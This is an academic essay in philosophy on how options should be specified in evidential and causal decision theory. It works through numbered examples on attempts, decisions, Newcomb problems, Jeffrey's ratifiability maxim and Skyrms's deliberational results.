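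A: 0.5 × 20 = 10

B: 1 × 11 = 11

This ranks B above A, although A offers an even chance of an extra $10 and B offers only an extra $1. The calculation discounts the $10 that you will get anyway. Pollock therefore subtracts the value of *nil*, his term for doing none of the alternatives, before discounting. A then scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1.

He needs one more correction. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill in a lottery, and A is the pointless action of holding a $20 bill and turning it around. You can try this only if you have won, so V(try A) is $20, while doing nothing is worth almost nothing on average. The difference is nearly $20, but turning the bill around wouldn't get you any of it. The right comparison is with doing nothing when you have the bill, which is also worth $20. The final rule is to choose the action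 with the highest score, where

score(A) = P(can try A) × [V(try A) − V(nil and can try A)]

Pollock proves that this ranks actions in the same order as the expected values of policies of the form "try to do A if you can try, and otherwise do nothing". In the example with the guaranteed $10, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15 and the policy for B is worth $11. These are $5 and $1 more than the $10 you would get by doing nothing.

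The mistake about the $20 bill is the same as the mistake about the arm, since in both cases the action is evidence of something good that it doesn't bring about. The same mistake can arise with attempts. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.01 that she has a condition that would prevent her from even trying to raise her arm, and let the other numbers be as before. Then trying scores −1 and not trying about −19.8, so by EDT she should try, just to get the good news that she can try. By Pollock's rule, trying scores 0.99 × (−1 − 0) = −0.99, so she should do nothing, which is the right answer.

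However, this rule is hard to fit into Jeffrey's theory. The proposition closest to the policy for A is "either I try A or I can't try A". If you are as likely as not to try A when you can, the probability that you try is 1/4 and the probability that you can't is 1/2. Supposing the proposition true therefore raises the probability that you can't try from 1/2 to 2/3, so its desirability is 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 10, or about 13.3, and not 15. Pollock gets 15 by keeping the probability that you can try at 1/2. Someone who wants options to be propositions would need a different proposition, perhaps that the agent adopts the policy, which sounds more like a decision than an attempt. Pollock also leaves open whether the usual conditions on preference are reasonable for policies.

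His rule also accounts for an agent who can't try, but not for one who can try but won't. Professor Procrastinate will be able to try to write his chapter next month, but he probably won't try.

### Can one fail to try?

Not everyone agrees with Pollock that we are sometimes unable to try. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that we can try to do things we are certain we can't do. Suppose you work for a company that makes walls, and you push one as hard as you can to show the shareholders that nobody could knock it over. If you only pretended to try, the demonstration would be a fraud. McGinn, in *Trying*, holds that nobody can try to do something they believe is impossible. The wall seems to me a good counterexample, since it would be odd to push with all your strength, see the wall fall over, and then say you hadn't been trying to knock it over.

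Holguín and Lederman also argue that trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it. If somebody asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, it makes little sense to answer "No, but I tried to try," because it is hard to see how you could have tried to try without trying. If they are right, nobody can try to try and fail, and they think this strengthens the case for treating attempts as options in decision theory.

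They would probably not be persuaded by Pollock's burned block example. They consider someone who says that she doesn't know how to try to lift a rock while staying still, and reply that she just hasn't thought of a way. If you ask her to lift it with her mind, she will stare at it and scrunch up her face. Perhaps someone could try to paint a burned block in a similar way. But this doesn't fully answer Pollock. Even if everyone who tries to try succeeds in trying, it doesn't follow that everyone is able to try. Someone who hasn't thought of a way to try can't try yet, and she may not think of one in time.

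An agent can also be unsure whether she is trying. Holguín and Lederman point out that tennis players try to put spin on a ball, and musicians try to play in tune, without thinking about it. They also argue that all trying is intentional but that we don't always know what we are intentionally doing, which would allow someone to try without knowing it. If so, an attempt doesn't strictly satisfy Deliberational Certainty.

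Philosophers also dispute whether an attempt can exist without any movement. Some people with a paralysed or amputated limb believe that they are moving it, and *trying and mental causation* reports that when they learn it didn't move, they insist that they at least tried. *Trying and the Arguments from Total Failure* questions how well we understand such attempts, but doesn't claim that they are impossible. Decision theory only needs "she tries to raise her arm" to be capable of being true when the arm is paralysed, whatever an attempt is made of, and these people's reports suggest that it is.

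Treating options as attempts makes the problem much smaller in practice. Suppose the agent's credence that she can't even try is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Not trying then scores about −0.2, compared with −1 for trying, so EDT permits her to leave her arm down. But if being unable to try were worth −10,000 to her, not trying would score about −2, and EDT would again recommend trying just because it would be good news about her ability to try.

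### Many ways of trying

Even an agent who is certain that she is trying may not have described her option fully enough. Suppose the hiker could try to ford the creek slowly, with a stick, or could just hurry across. As before, getting across is worth 10, losing her footing −40, and going upstream 6. She thinks she would have a 95% chance of getting across with the stick and a 50% chance if she hurried. Trying with the stick is therefore worth 7.5, and hurrying is worth −15. If she expects that she would hurry four times in five,

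V(try to ford) = 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × (−15) = −10.5

So she walks upstream, although the best thing she could do is to pick up a stick and cross. The traveller who listed "take a train" as an option without saying which train made the same mistake.

This problem gets worse as the notion of trying gets broader. Holguín and Lederman use a very permissive notion, on which someone who trained for Everest and bought plane tickets to Nepal has tried to climb it, even if a pandemic kept her at home. They need something like this to show that trying is hard to fail at, and it also lets them say that we try to do things that take no effort. Others find that odd, since we wouldn't normally describe someone toasting a bagel as trying to toast it (*Are you trying?*). The permissive notion does provide an attempt for nearly everything an agent might do. But "try to climb Everest" then covers both buying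 a ticket and setting out for the summit in a storm, which have very different expected values.

Attempts can also overlap, whereas options are supposed to be mutually exclusive. Holguín and Lederman describe a darts player who has learned that she is most likely to hit the bullseye if she tries not to hit it and aims about a foot above it. When she needs a bullseye, she tries to hit it by trying not to. The same throw is then both an attempt to hit the bullseye and an attempt not to hit it, so the two attempts can't both belong to the same partition.

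We could describe attempts in more detail, but an agent can't always do this for herself. Schwarz uses Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. He adjusts his posture to the wind and to what he knows about his rifle, and in effect chooses between thousands of slightly different ways of holding it. "Try to hit the target" is true of nearly all of them. We could tell them apart by listing the forces in his joints, but he doesn't know what those forces are. Deciding to shoot wouldn't by itself make him certain that he was trying to produce one set of forces rather than another.

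## Are options decisions?

An agent who can't try to do something may still be able to decide to do it. Suppose your opponent in a war game has secretly destroyed your only plane. You can't try to attack with it, but you can decide to, because you think it is still in its hangar. A decision is the mental event that ends deliberation and normally causes the act, so most of what can go wrong with an act goes wrong after the decision. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that an agent's options are her decisions. Later writers have mostly responded to Hedden's 2012 version.

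### Hedden's requirements

Hedden asks what an agent ought to do given her beliefs, which may not be what would turn out best. If your friend has a headance and you have good reason to think some pills are painkillers, there is a sense in which you ought to hand them over even if they are actually rat poison. Hedden thinks we should be able to use a theory of this "ought" to give the agent advice she can follow, to judge when she deserves criticism, and to predict what she will do if she is rational.

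He argues that options must meet three requirements if the theory is to do all this. The agent must be able to take each of her options, since it would be useless to advise her to do the impossible and unfair to criticise her for not doing it. She must also believe that she can take them, which is why Jane shouldn't ford a creek she doubts she can cross. Finally, her options must depend only on her mental states, so that anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

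Hedden supports this last requirement, mental dependence, by imagining that Jane has a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires, who faces a similar creek but isn't strong enough to cross it. Suppose Jane's best option is to cross, while her twin's is to go home. We would then have to predict that Jane wades in and her twin turns back, although nothing in their minds differs. If both went home, only Jane would deserve criticism. And neither could work out what she ought to do, because she couldn't tell whether she was the strong one.

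Three simpler theories each fail at least one of the requirements.

| Options are the things that the agent | Is she able to take them? | Does she believe she is? | Do agents with the same mental states have the same ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| can do | Yes | Not always | No |
| believes she can do | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| knows she can do | Yes | Yes | No |

If options are whatever the agent believes she can do, an overconfident twin may have to cross a creek that would sweep her away. Requiring the agent to know that she can do it prevents this, because nobody can know something false. But if Jane and her twin are both confident, only Jane knows that she can cross, so they have different options again. The twin also cannot tell that crossing isn't one of her options.

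Hedden concludes that an agent's options are propositions of the form "she now decides to do such-and-such", provided she can make them true. Jane and her twin can both decide to ford the creek, go upstream or turn back. The difference in their strength affects only what happens after they decide. Since they have the same credences, each decision has the same value for both of them.

Hedden intends "decides" to cover everything the agent decides at that moment. Deciding only to cross the creek and deciding to cross it and then camp are different options, and she can't take both. Her options therefore never overlap, and there is only one way to list them. Professor Procrastinate can decide to decline the invitation, or decide to accept it and leave the writing open. He may not be able to decide to accept and write, since he doesn't believe he would carry out that decision. Even if he can,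 deciding won't get the chapter written, so he should decide to decline. Hedden adds that we might still criticise the professor for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that he is, but not for declining.

This account also limits what we can call irrational. Some philosophers argue that certain preferences are irrational because they would lead an agent through a series of trades that is bound to lose her money. On Hedden's view, she can't choose the whole series, because each decision belongs to a single moment. If each decision was reasonable when she made it, her overall loss doesn't show that she was irrational.

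### What a decision is worth

Someone who rejects Hedden's requirements could still have reasons to count decisions as options. Schwarz finds such reasons in a 1983 article by the philosopher Paul Weirich. Schwarz also lists others who have made similar proposals, including Sobel, and Joyce in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Many of our choices concern what we will do later, such as what to cook tonight or where to go on holiday. The immediate result of such a choice is an intention. If options had to be present movements, someone who decided on a holiday while sitting in an armchair would have chosen only to keep sitting.

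A decision can also have costs and benefits of its own. If you have been worrying about a choice for weeks, it may be sensible to settle it just to stop worrying. Hedden describes someone who would rather stay at home than go to church tomorrow, but who believes that God punishes people for deciding to stay away, though not for forgetting or sleeping through their alarms. Suppose staying at home is worth 5, going to church 0, and the punishment −100. She fully expects to go, so if she stays at home, the probability that she decided to is only 0.02.

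V(stay at home) = 5 + 0.02 × (−100) = 3

V(decide to stay at home) = 5 − 100 = −95

If her options are staying at home and going to church, EDT ranks staying at home higher. If they are deciding to stay at home and deciding to go, EDT ranks deciding to go, which is worth at least 0, far higher. The mistake resembles the one about closing your eyes, but here it wouldn't be enough to list "intentionally stay at home" as an option. If she decided to stay at home and a friend then dragged her to church, she wouldn't have stayed at home, but she would still have made the decision that God punishes.

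In the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, you are paid for deciding to do something, whether or not you then do it. In an hour, someone will offer you a drink containing a toxin that will make you ill for a short time. You will receive a large sum of money if you decide now to drink it. Suppose the money is worth 100 and the illness −10, and let d be the probability that you will drink the toxin if you decide to.

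V(decide to drink) = 100 − 10d

Deciding to drink is worth at least 90, while deciding not to drink is worth 0. So if you can decide to drink, you should. But in an hour you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you have the money, drinking would leave you with 90 and refusing with 100. You can see this now, so you expect you would refuse.

Philosophers disagree about whether you can decide to do something you expect not to do. Michael Bratman holds that you can decide to do something only if you don't believe the decision would be ineffective. If he is right, "decide to drink" isn't one of your options, and you can't get the money. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a prisoner on the way to interrogation could decide not to betray his comrades, even though he knew he would give in under torture. Some readers take her to mean that we can decide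 to do anything. If we can, you can decide to drink, collect your 100 and then refuse to drink.

Hedden doesn't need to choose between these views, because on both, the decisions you can make depend only on your mental states. But the views differ on what you should do in the toxin case. If options are the decisions an agent can make, we can't tell what her options are until we know what it takes to make a decision.

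### Demons, angels and buses

Things outside the mind can also prevent a decision. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone secretly monitoring a person's thoughts, ready to intervene if the person is about to make the wrong choice. In Hedden's version, a demon will strike you down if it detects that you are about to make a certain decision. You believe you can make this decision, but you can't. Someone in the same mental state could make it if no demon were watching.

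Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone in this position. Suppose the demon would block the decision that looks best to you. It isn't true that you ought to make that decision, because you can't. It also isn't true that you ought to make some other decision, because all the others look worse. So there is nothing you ought to do.

Koon argues that this exempts too many people. Suppose you have some savings and could decide to invest them, buy lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel is watching without your knowledge and will alter your brain if you are about to decide on the woodchipper. You never consider the woodchipper, and you waste the money on lottery tickets. You ought to have invested it, and the angel's presence does not excuse you.

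In later work, Hedden restricted the exemption to people who are prevented from making the decision that looks best to them. Koon answers with a case in which an imp will intervene only if you are about to decide to invest. It would still be irrational there to jump into a woodchipper when you could have bought lottery tickets.

Koon also has a more general argument, which doesn't need demons and doesn't depend on options being decisions:

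1. For any agent at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who is about to die, perhaps because an unseen bus is about to hit her.
2. Even a simple decision takes time, so this duplicate can't take any of the options that she seems to have.
3. If an agent must be able to take her options, the duplicate has none.
4. If agents in the same mental state have the same options, the original agent has none either.
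5. This is true of every agent at every moment, so nobody ever has any options.

This conclusion applies to every agent except one that could act instantaneously. Hedden has accepted elsewhere that ideally rational agents wouldn't need time to meet the demands of rationality, and that humans fall short of this ideal. But Koon points out that being less than perfectly rational is very different from having no options.

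Koon keeps the ability requirement and gives up mental dependence. Without the ability requirement, decision theory could require us to end all wars this instant or to have cured cancer last Tuesday. Requiring the agent to believe she can take an option wouldn't help much, since someone could mistakenly believe she can do these things.

Hedden could avoid the general argument by exempting only agents who can't do anything at all. This seems reasonable, because someone about to be hit by a bus can't choose well or badly in the time she has left. But the guardian angel case is enough to refute mental dependence. Two people could have exactly the same mental states and plenty of time to act, while only one has an angel who would stop him from deciding to jump into a woodchipper.

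Koon's position also has a drawback. Suppose you freely buy lottery tickets, unaware that an imp would have stopped you from investing. You believe you have passed up something better, and you seem to deserve criticism for it. But on Koon's account you have taken your best option. Koon admits that this result is unhappy but thinks it is better than excusing you whatever you do.

In Koon's view, the case of Jane's twin never supported mental dependence. If the twin is confident that she can cross, the problem is that she is wrong about her own options, and that would be a problem even if Jane didn't exist. Ideally, agents would never be mistaken about their options, but no theory can guarantee this, because what we can do depends partly on what happens next. Hedden could claim at most that we are seldom mistaken about which decisions we can make. Koon thinks we are at least as reliable about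 simple bodily movements. This is plausible, since a smoker may know that she can lift a finger without knowing whether she can decide to give up smoking.

Koon's own account therefore makes no sharp distinction between bodily and mental acts. Each option specifies what the agent will do over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty she consciously controls. However, the example of the possibly paralysed arm showed that being nearly certain of one's options isn't enough for EDT.

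### Doubts about what one can decide

The same problem arises for decisions. Schwarz mentions an agent who merely suspects that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. Suppose her credence in the demon is 0.2. Turning left is worth 10, turning right 8, and being struck down −100. If the demon exists, she can't decide to turn left, so supposing that she does decide to turn left rules out the demon.

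V(decide to turn left) = 10

V(decide to turn right) = 8

So by EDT she should decide to turn left. But if she tries to make that decision, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12. EDT's calculation leaves out the danger that she will be unable to decide, just as the value of fording the creek left out the danger of failing to get across. Schwarz points out that CDT goes wrong too, since it also supposes that she makes the decision. Hedden's exemption wouldn't help her, because there may be no demon, in which case she is an ordinary agent with a choice to make.

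Schwarz partly agrees with Hedden about real demons. A demon might make you decide to turn right whenever you are about to decide to turn left, and vice versa. If you are rational and have good reason to turn left, you will then end up deciding to turn right. Schwarz would rather restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions than extend it to this case. But he denies that this restriction saves Hedden's claim about the mind. If a demon could stop someone from making a decision, then what people can decide depends on facts outside their minds, whether or not decision theory applies to them.

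Schwarz also doubts that agents are always certain of what they have decided. After deciding to turn left, you might still wonder whether you have really made up your mind, or whether you have the willpower to decide such a thing. If an option has to be something you can become certain of just by deciding, then "I decide to turn left" may not qualify.

For skilled action, describing decisions finely enough is as hard as describing attempts. "Decide to shoot" is too coarse for Jeffrey's marksman, and Schwarz argues that specifying exact angles doesn't work either. If someone offered the marksman a prize for deciding on one particular set of angles, then according to EDT he should make that decision, and he would seem irrational if he didn't win. But he has no idea how to choose those angles rather than others. Schwarz thinks that treating options as decisions is on the right track, but that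 we need another way to represent them.

### Decisions one is certain one can make

In his 2018 thesis, Mullen argues that an agent's options are exactly the decisions she is certain she can make. He accepts that she may be wrong about some of them, and not only in cases involving demons. An addict may be certain that she can decide to stop smoking and find that she can't. Someone terrified of water may be unable to decide to swim across a river.

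Mullen uses a case about three levers to argue against counting as options only the decisions that an agent is certain she can make and really can make. Pulling lever A or lever C would be very good, and pulling lever B would be terrible. The agent can in fact decide to pull A or B, but not C. She is certain that she can decide to pull B or C, and that she can't decide to pull A. Deciding to pull B is the only decision that meets both conditions, so it would be her only option and she would have to choose it. This can't be right, because she believes she can make a better decision (to pull C) and really can make a better one (to pull A).

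So Mullen gives up the requirement that an agent be able to take each of her options. To avoid telling her to do the impossible, he changes the rule for choosing so that she ought to do as much as she can of her best option. He treats deciding as part of trying, and trying as part of acting. If pulling a lever were her best option, but a demon would strike her down just before she succeeded, she ought to try to pull it. If she couldn't even decide to pull it, there would be nothing she ought to do. Mullen adds that an agent ought not to take any option that is worse than another.

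Applied to Koon's imp, these rules correctly imply that you ought not to jump into the woodchipper. But they also imply that you ought not to buy lottery tickets, because investing looks better, even though you can't decide to invest. Koon's account at least ranks the tickets above the woodchipper, but you couldn't follow his advice to buy them unless you knew about the imp.

Certainty is a demanding condition, and Mullen relaxes it for doubts that affect all of an agent's options equally. A small chance that the agent will have a heart attack before she can decide anything doesn't change how she should rank her decisions. A suspected demon who would block only one decision does change the ranking. For such cases, Mullen adds a different kind of option, the conditional proposition that if the agent were able to make the decision, she would make it. Supposing this proposition true doesn't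 rule out the demon, so the danger can still affect how she ranks the option. The option resembles Pollock's policy of trying to do something if one can, but it is no longer a decision, and Mullen acknowledges that it isn't like an action.

He argues for decisions because he thinks other accounts of options give the wrong advice in particular cases. His argument doesn't rest on our knowing our own minds. Suppose we count "accept and write" among Professor Procrastinate's options, because nothing would stop him except himself. Then Procrastinate ought to choose it, however sure he is that he won't write. Now suppose a colleague is just as lazy but thinks she might die before the chapter is due. She isn't certain that she can accept and write, so her options are just to accept or to decline, and she ought to decline. Her laziness then counts against accepting while his doesn't, only because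 she is less sure of living long enough.

Mullen finds this difference unacceptable, and it does seem hard to defend. But it counts against options that extend over a long time, not against immediate bodily acts. He grants that both professors should decline if their options include only what they can make sure of now, and declining could then be either saying no or deciding to say no.

### The options people think of

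*Options as mentalia*, a short paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, also places options in the mind but doesn't identify them with decisions. In this account, options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent considers feasible for herself. The paper addresses the psychological question of how people come to have the options they choose between. Someone choosing where to take her partner for dinner doesn't choose from all the restaurants in town, because she hasn't heard of some of them. A painter may choose between pictures she has only just imagined.

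This explains why people have few enough options to consider, whereas Koon's account gives them more than anyone could list. It also distinguishes two reasons why something might not be an option for someone. Becoming a doctor may not be an option for one person because she has never been able to imagine it, and for another because she can imagine it clearly but believes that people like her can't do it.

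But decision theory would still need a way to correct the options people think of. Jane's overconfident twin thinks she can cross the creek, so on this account crossing is one of her options even if she can't.

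## Does the choice of options change what evidential decision theory recommends?

Whether options are movements or decisions makes a practical difference when people may fail to do what they decide. Suppose half of all people carry a "twitch gene" that will make them ill later in life, which is worth −100 to them. Pressing a certain button is worth 10 and has no effect on anyone's genes. Half of carriers and half of non-carriers decide to press it. But the gene also affects the muscles, making 40% of the carriers who decide not to press the button press it involuntarily. Everyone else does what they decide.

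### The twitch gene

The agent doesn't know whether she is a carrier, and her credences match these frequencies. A hundred people would divide up like this:

| | Carriers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to press, and press | 25 | 25 |
| Decide not to press, but press | 10 | 0 |
| Decide not to press, and don't | 15 | 25 |

Suppose her options are movements, so she can press or not press. Sixty people press, and 35 of them are carriers, so the probability that she has the gene given that she presses is 35/60, or about 0.583. Forty people don't press, and 15 of them are carriers, so the probability that she has the gene given that she doesn't press is 15/40, or 0.375.

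V(press) = 10 + 0.583 × (−100) = −48.3

V(don't press) = 0.375 × (−100) = −37.5

EDT therefore advises her not to press. Now suppose her options are decisions. Carriers make up half of those who decide to press and half of those who decide not to. Everyone who decides to press gets the 10, while 10 of the 50 who decide not to press get it by accident.

V(decide to press) = 0.5 × (−100) + 10 = −40

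V(decide not to press) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.2 × 10 = −48

Now EDT advises her to decide to press. Her credences and values are the same in both calculations, and only the list of options has changed.

Deciding to press is the right answer here, even for someone who thinks a choice should depend on what it indicates. Her decision indicates nothing about the gene. Deciding to press gets her 10 for certain instead of a one in five chance of 10, which accounts for the whole difference of 8. Not pressing scores well only because the twitch affects carriers, so people who manage not to press are healthier than average. As with the possibly paralysed arm, she can't choose to get that good news.

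The bad advice doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to decide to press. As she becomes more certain that she will, V(press) rises towards −40, but V(don't press) stays at −37.5. Replacing "press" with "intentionally press" wouldn't help either, because intentionally pressing is worth −40 and still ranks below not pressing.

### A gene that acts on the decision

Suppose instead that the gene affects what people decide. Carriers decide to press with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2, and everyone does what they have decided. Of a hundred people, 40 carriers and 10 others press, while 10 carriers and 40 others don't.

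V(press) = 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −70

V(don't press) = 0.2 × (−100) = −20

Since nobody's hand slips, "I decide to press" is true in exactly the same cases as "I press", and the two have the same value. On either description, EDT recommends not pressing, while CDT recommends pressing because pressing makes her better off by 10 whatever genes she has.

The twitch gene can move the hand after the agent has decided, so counting decisions as options removes its influence from the comparison. But this removes only correlations that arise after the decision, and the decision gene has its influence before then. Even a fairly weak remaining correlation can affect what EDT recommends. If carriers decided to press 55% of the time and others 45% of the time, pressing and not pressing would both be worth −45, and any stronger influence would lead EDT to advise against pressing.

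Cases like the decision gene are known as Newcomb problems, after a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the puzzle, a very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1 million in a second box only if he expects you to take the second box alone. Whatever he has done, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking just the second, but taking just the second is excellent evidence that it contains the million.

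Suppose the gene influences the agent's decision only by producing an urge to press that she can feel. If she notices the urge, her credence that she has the gene might be 0.8 whether or not she presses. Pressing is then worth −70 and not pressing −80, so EDT recommends pressing. The urge isn't an option, because she can't choose whether to have it, but once she knows about it, her decision gives her no further evidence about whether she has the gene.

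The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this into a general defence of EDT, which Sobel examines in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986). Eells imagines an agent who calculates desirabilities, notices which way she is inclined to choose, and recalculates until nothing changes. By then, he argues, her credences about things she can't influence no longer depend on what she does. But this defence requires an agent who monitors her own deliberation closely, and Eells wanted decision theory to apply to less sophisticated people.

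### Jeffrey's maxim of ratification

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey tried to deal with Newcomb problems by changing the decision rule to require ratifiable choices. An option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as its rivals supposing one has chosen it. Jeffrey summed this up as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

This requires "I choose A" and "I perform A" to be separate propositions. The agent supposes that she has made a final choice of A and then compares performing A with performing each alternative B. If choosing and performing were the same, she would have to suppose that she performs both A and B, which has probability zero, and Jeffrey's formula would give no value. So there has to be some chance that she won't do what she chose. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's examples of how this could happen, which include dying,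 having a stroke, and being secretly given a drug that makes one confess. Changing one's mind doesn't count, because the supposition concerns the final choice.

To apply this to the decision gene, suppose that one person in a hundred slips and does the opposite of what they chose, and that carriers are no more likely to slip than anyone else. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.8 on the supposition that she has chosen to press, and 0.2 on the supposition that she has chosen not to. Learning whether her hand slipped wouldn't change either credence.

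| | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she has chosen to press | 10 − 80 = −70 | −80 |
| Supposing she has chosen not to press | 10 − 20 = −10 | −20 |

Pressing is better by 10 in both rows. So pressing is ratifiable, and not pressing isn't, because someone who had chosen not to press would wish her hand would slip. The ordinary desirabilities are still about −69.4 for pressing and −20.6 for not pressing, so without the new rule, adding the slips wouldn't have changed EDT's advice.

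Joyce's encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes the proposal as a two-stage rule. The agent eliminates the options that aren't ratifiable, then picks the one with the highest desirability from those that remain. The rule uses no explicitly causal notions, but, as Sobel notes, it does require decisions to be distinct from acts and prior to them. The options are still acts, but the agent evaluates them from the position she would be in after deciding.

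### Slips that are evidence

The argument assumes that knowledge of the choice screens off the act from the gene. This means that once the choice is given, the act provides no further evidence about the gene:

P(gene | choose A and perform B) = P(gene | choose A)

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* points out that even if rational choices give an agent no evidence about the state of the world, her acts may still do so unless they are suitably correlated with her choices. In the twitch gene case, someone who presses after choosing not to must be a carrier, so pressing can be evidence of the gene even if choosing to press is not.

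Jeffrey knew about the problem by the time his second edition appeared. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, they each serve four years, and if neither does, they each serve one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each prisoner thinks the other will almost certainly make the same choice he does. Staying silent is worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so EDT recommends silence, even though confessing would shorten a prisoner's sentence whatever the other one did.

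If slips are independent, only confessing is ratifiable, which is the answer Jeffrey wanted. A prisoner who has chosen to confess expects the other to confess too, whether or not he carries out his own choice, so confessing is worth about −4 and staying silent about −10. If he has chosen silence, he expects the other to stay silent, but confessing is still worth more, at about 0 compared with about −1 for silence.

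But Jeffrey describes a variant, which he credits to Bas van Fraassen. According to Sobel, who quotes the passage from page 20, the influences that would stop one prisoner from carrying out his choice would probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who had chosen to confess would then take his own failure to do so as a sign that the other had failed too. Supposing he has chosen to confess, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so confessing isn't ratifiable, though silence is. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess, so he could no longer claim that ratifiability solved every Newcomb problem.

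The same thing can happen with the decision gene. Suppose that 10% of the carriers who choose not to press press anyway, that 10% of the non-carriers who choose to press fail to, and that nobody else slips. If she supposes she has chosen to press, not pressing would prove that she isn't a carrier, so it would be worth 0, compared with about −71.6 for pressing. If she supposes she has chosen not to press, pressing would prove that she is a carrier, so it would be worth −90, compared with about −18.4 for not pressing. Not pressing is then the only ratifiable option.

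Making the slips rarer doesn't solve this. The calculation is conditional on a slip having happened, so the result depends on how much more likely one group is to slip than the other, and hardly at all on whether the chance of a slip was one in ten or one in a million. When slips are rare, pressing stops being ratifiable if non-carriers are more than about 1.7 times as likely as carriers to fail to press after choosing to. So an agent could be practically certain that she will do what she chooses, and the rule's recommendation would still depend on her beliefs about accidents she doesn't expect.

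Ratifiability also does badly with the twitch gene, where treating decisions as options worked well. On the supposition that the agent has chosen not to press, pressing is worth −90 and not pressing −37.5, so not pressing is ratifiable. We can't test whether pressing is ratifiable in the original example, because nobody who chooses to press fails to. If we add a few failures that are independent of the gene, pressing is worth −40 on the supposition that she chose it, and not pressing −50, so pressing is ratifiable too. But not pressing still has the higher desirability, so the two-stage rule recommends it. Combining the remedies isn't simple, because if decisions are the options, the agent would have to evaluate deciding not to press on the supposition that she has finally decided to press, and that combination again has a probability of zero.

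### The popcorn problem

Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's variant is plausible, since a stroke that stops one prisoner from confessing is unlikely to strike the other as well. He still counts it as a counterexample because it is possible, but he thinks he has a better one.

Someone at the cinema would like some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, the word POPCORN flashes on the screen too quickly for him to notice, and that he almost certainly won't go for popcorn unless the flashed word influences him. Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. His credence that there is popcorn is 0.05, but it is 0.95 given that he goes and close to zero given that he stays.

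V(go) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9

V(stay) = about 0

EDT recommends that the man go for popcorn, although he is nearly sure that he would find none. Eells's method of recalculation makes this worse, because when the man notices that he is inclined to go, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, and going then looks sensible.

Ratifiability doesn't help him either. On the supposition that he has chosen to go, he is confident that there is popcorn, and he would remain confident even if a truck hit him on the way. Going is worth about 9 and staying −1.9, so going is ratifiable. On the supposition that he has chosen to stay, learning that he was going anyway would suggest that the signal had affected him. Going would again be worth about 9, compared with about 0 for staying, so staying isn't ratifiable. These are natural assumptions about why he might fail to carry out his choice,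 and they lead to the wrong answer.

One could reply that if he goes because of a calculation, the signal isn't causing him to go, so his going shouldn't convince him that there is popcorn. Sobel anticipates a reply like this and mentions that the correlation could instead come from a manager who predicts who will want popcorn and stocks it accordingly. But then going is less obviously a mistake, because people who go nearly always find popcorn.

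### What ratifiability achieves

The trouble with slips arises because Jeffrey uses them to work out what the alternatives would be worth. Skyrms defines ratifiability without them. First, one picks out a set of states K that the agent can't influence and that, together with her acts, settle everything she cares about. The causal value of an act B on the supposition that she performs A is then

U(B | A) = sum over states K of P(K | A) × V(B and K)

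and A is ratifiable if V(A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. With the decision gene, V(press) is −70 and U(don't press | press) is 0.8 × (−100) = −80, so pressing is ratifiable. Not pressing isn't, because V(don't press) is −20 and U(press | don't press) is −10. The definition also makes pressing the only ratifiable movement in the case of the twitch gene.

This works because the theorist has already classed the gene as something the agent can't influence. Skyrms points out that anyone who has made that judgment could just use causal expected utility. With either gene, the causal expected utility is −40 for pressing and −50 for not pressing.

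Skyrms proves a result that favours ratifiable acts. Suppose an agent's credences in the states conditional on her acts change continuously as she deliberates, and she settles on an act that remains ratifiable until she becomes certain of it. Then that act has the highest causal expected utility at the moment she becomes certain, so CDT would not recommend abandoning it.

EDT and CDT can still disagree at the end of deliberation. Skyrms imagines a nice demon who predicts which of two acts an agent will perform and, if he is right, rewards her with 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. She is certain that he is right, and has a credence of 0.9 that he predicted the first act. The desirabilities of the acts are 1 and 2, while their causal values are 0.9 and 0.2, so EDT recommends the second act and CDT recommends the first. Both acts are ratifiable, so eliminating unratifiable acts doesn't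 remove the disagreement.

Sometimes no option is ratifiable. For example, a mean demon might predict which of two acts an agent will perform, then fine her 50 if he correctly predicts the first, 100 if he correctly predicts the second, and nothing if he is wrong. Whichever act she supposes she has chosen, the other looks better. Skyrms thinks that an agent who foresees this may as well choose the act with the highest current expected utility and accept that she will regret it.

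He also shows that an agent with enough self-knowledge can't face the problem that Jeffrey was trying to solve. If she knows that she will maximise causal expected utility after considering any new information, and knows how she would break a tie, she is already certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In the decision gene case, she must be certain that she will press. Not pressing then has probability zero and no defined desirability, so EDT can't rank it above pressing. But this is a poor defence of EDT, because it assumes an agent who was going to follow CDT anyway.

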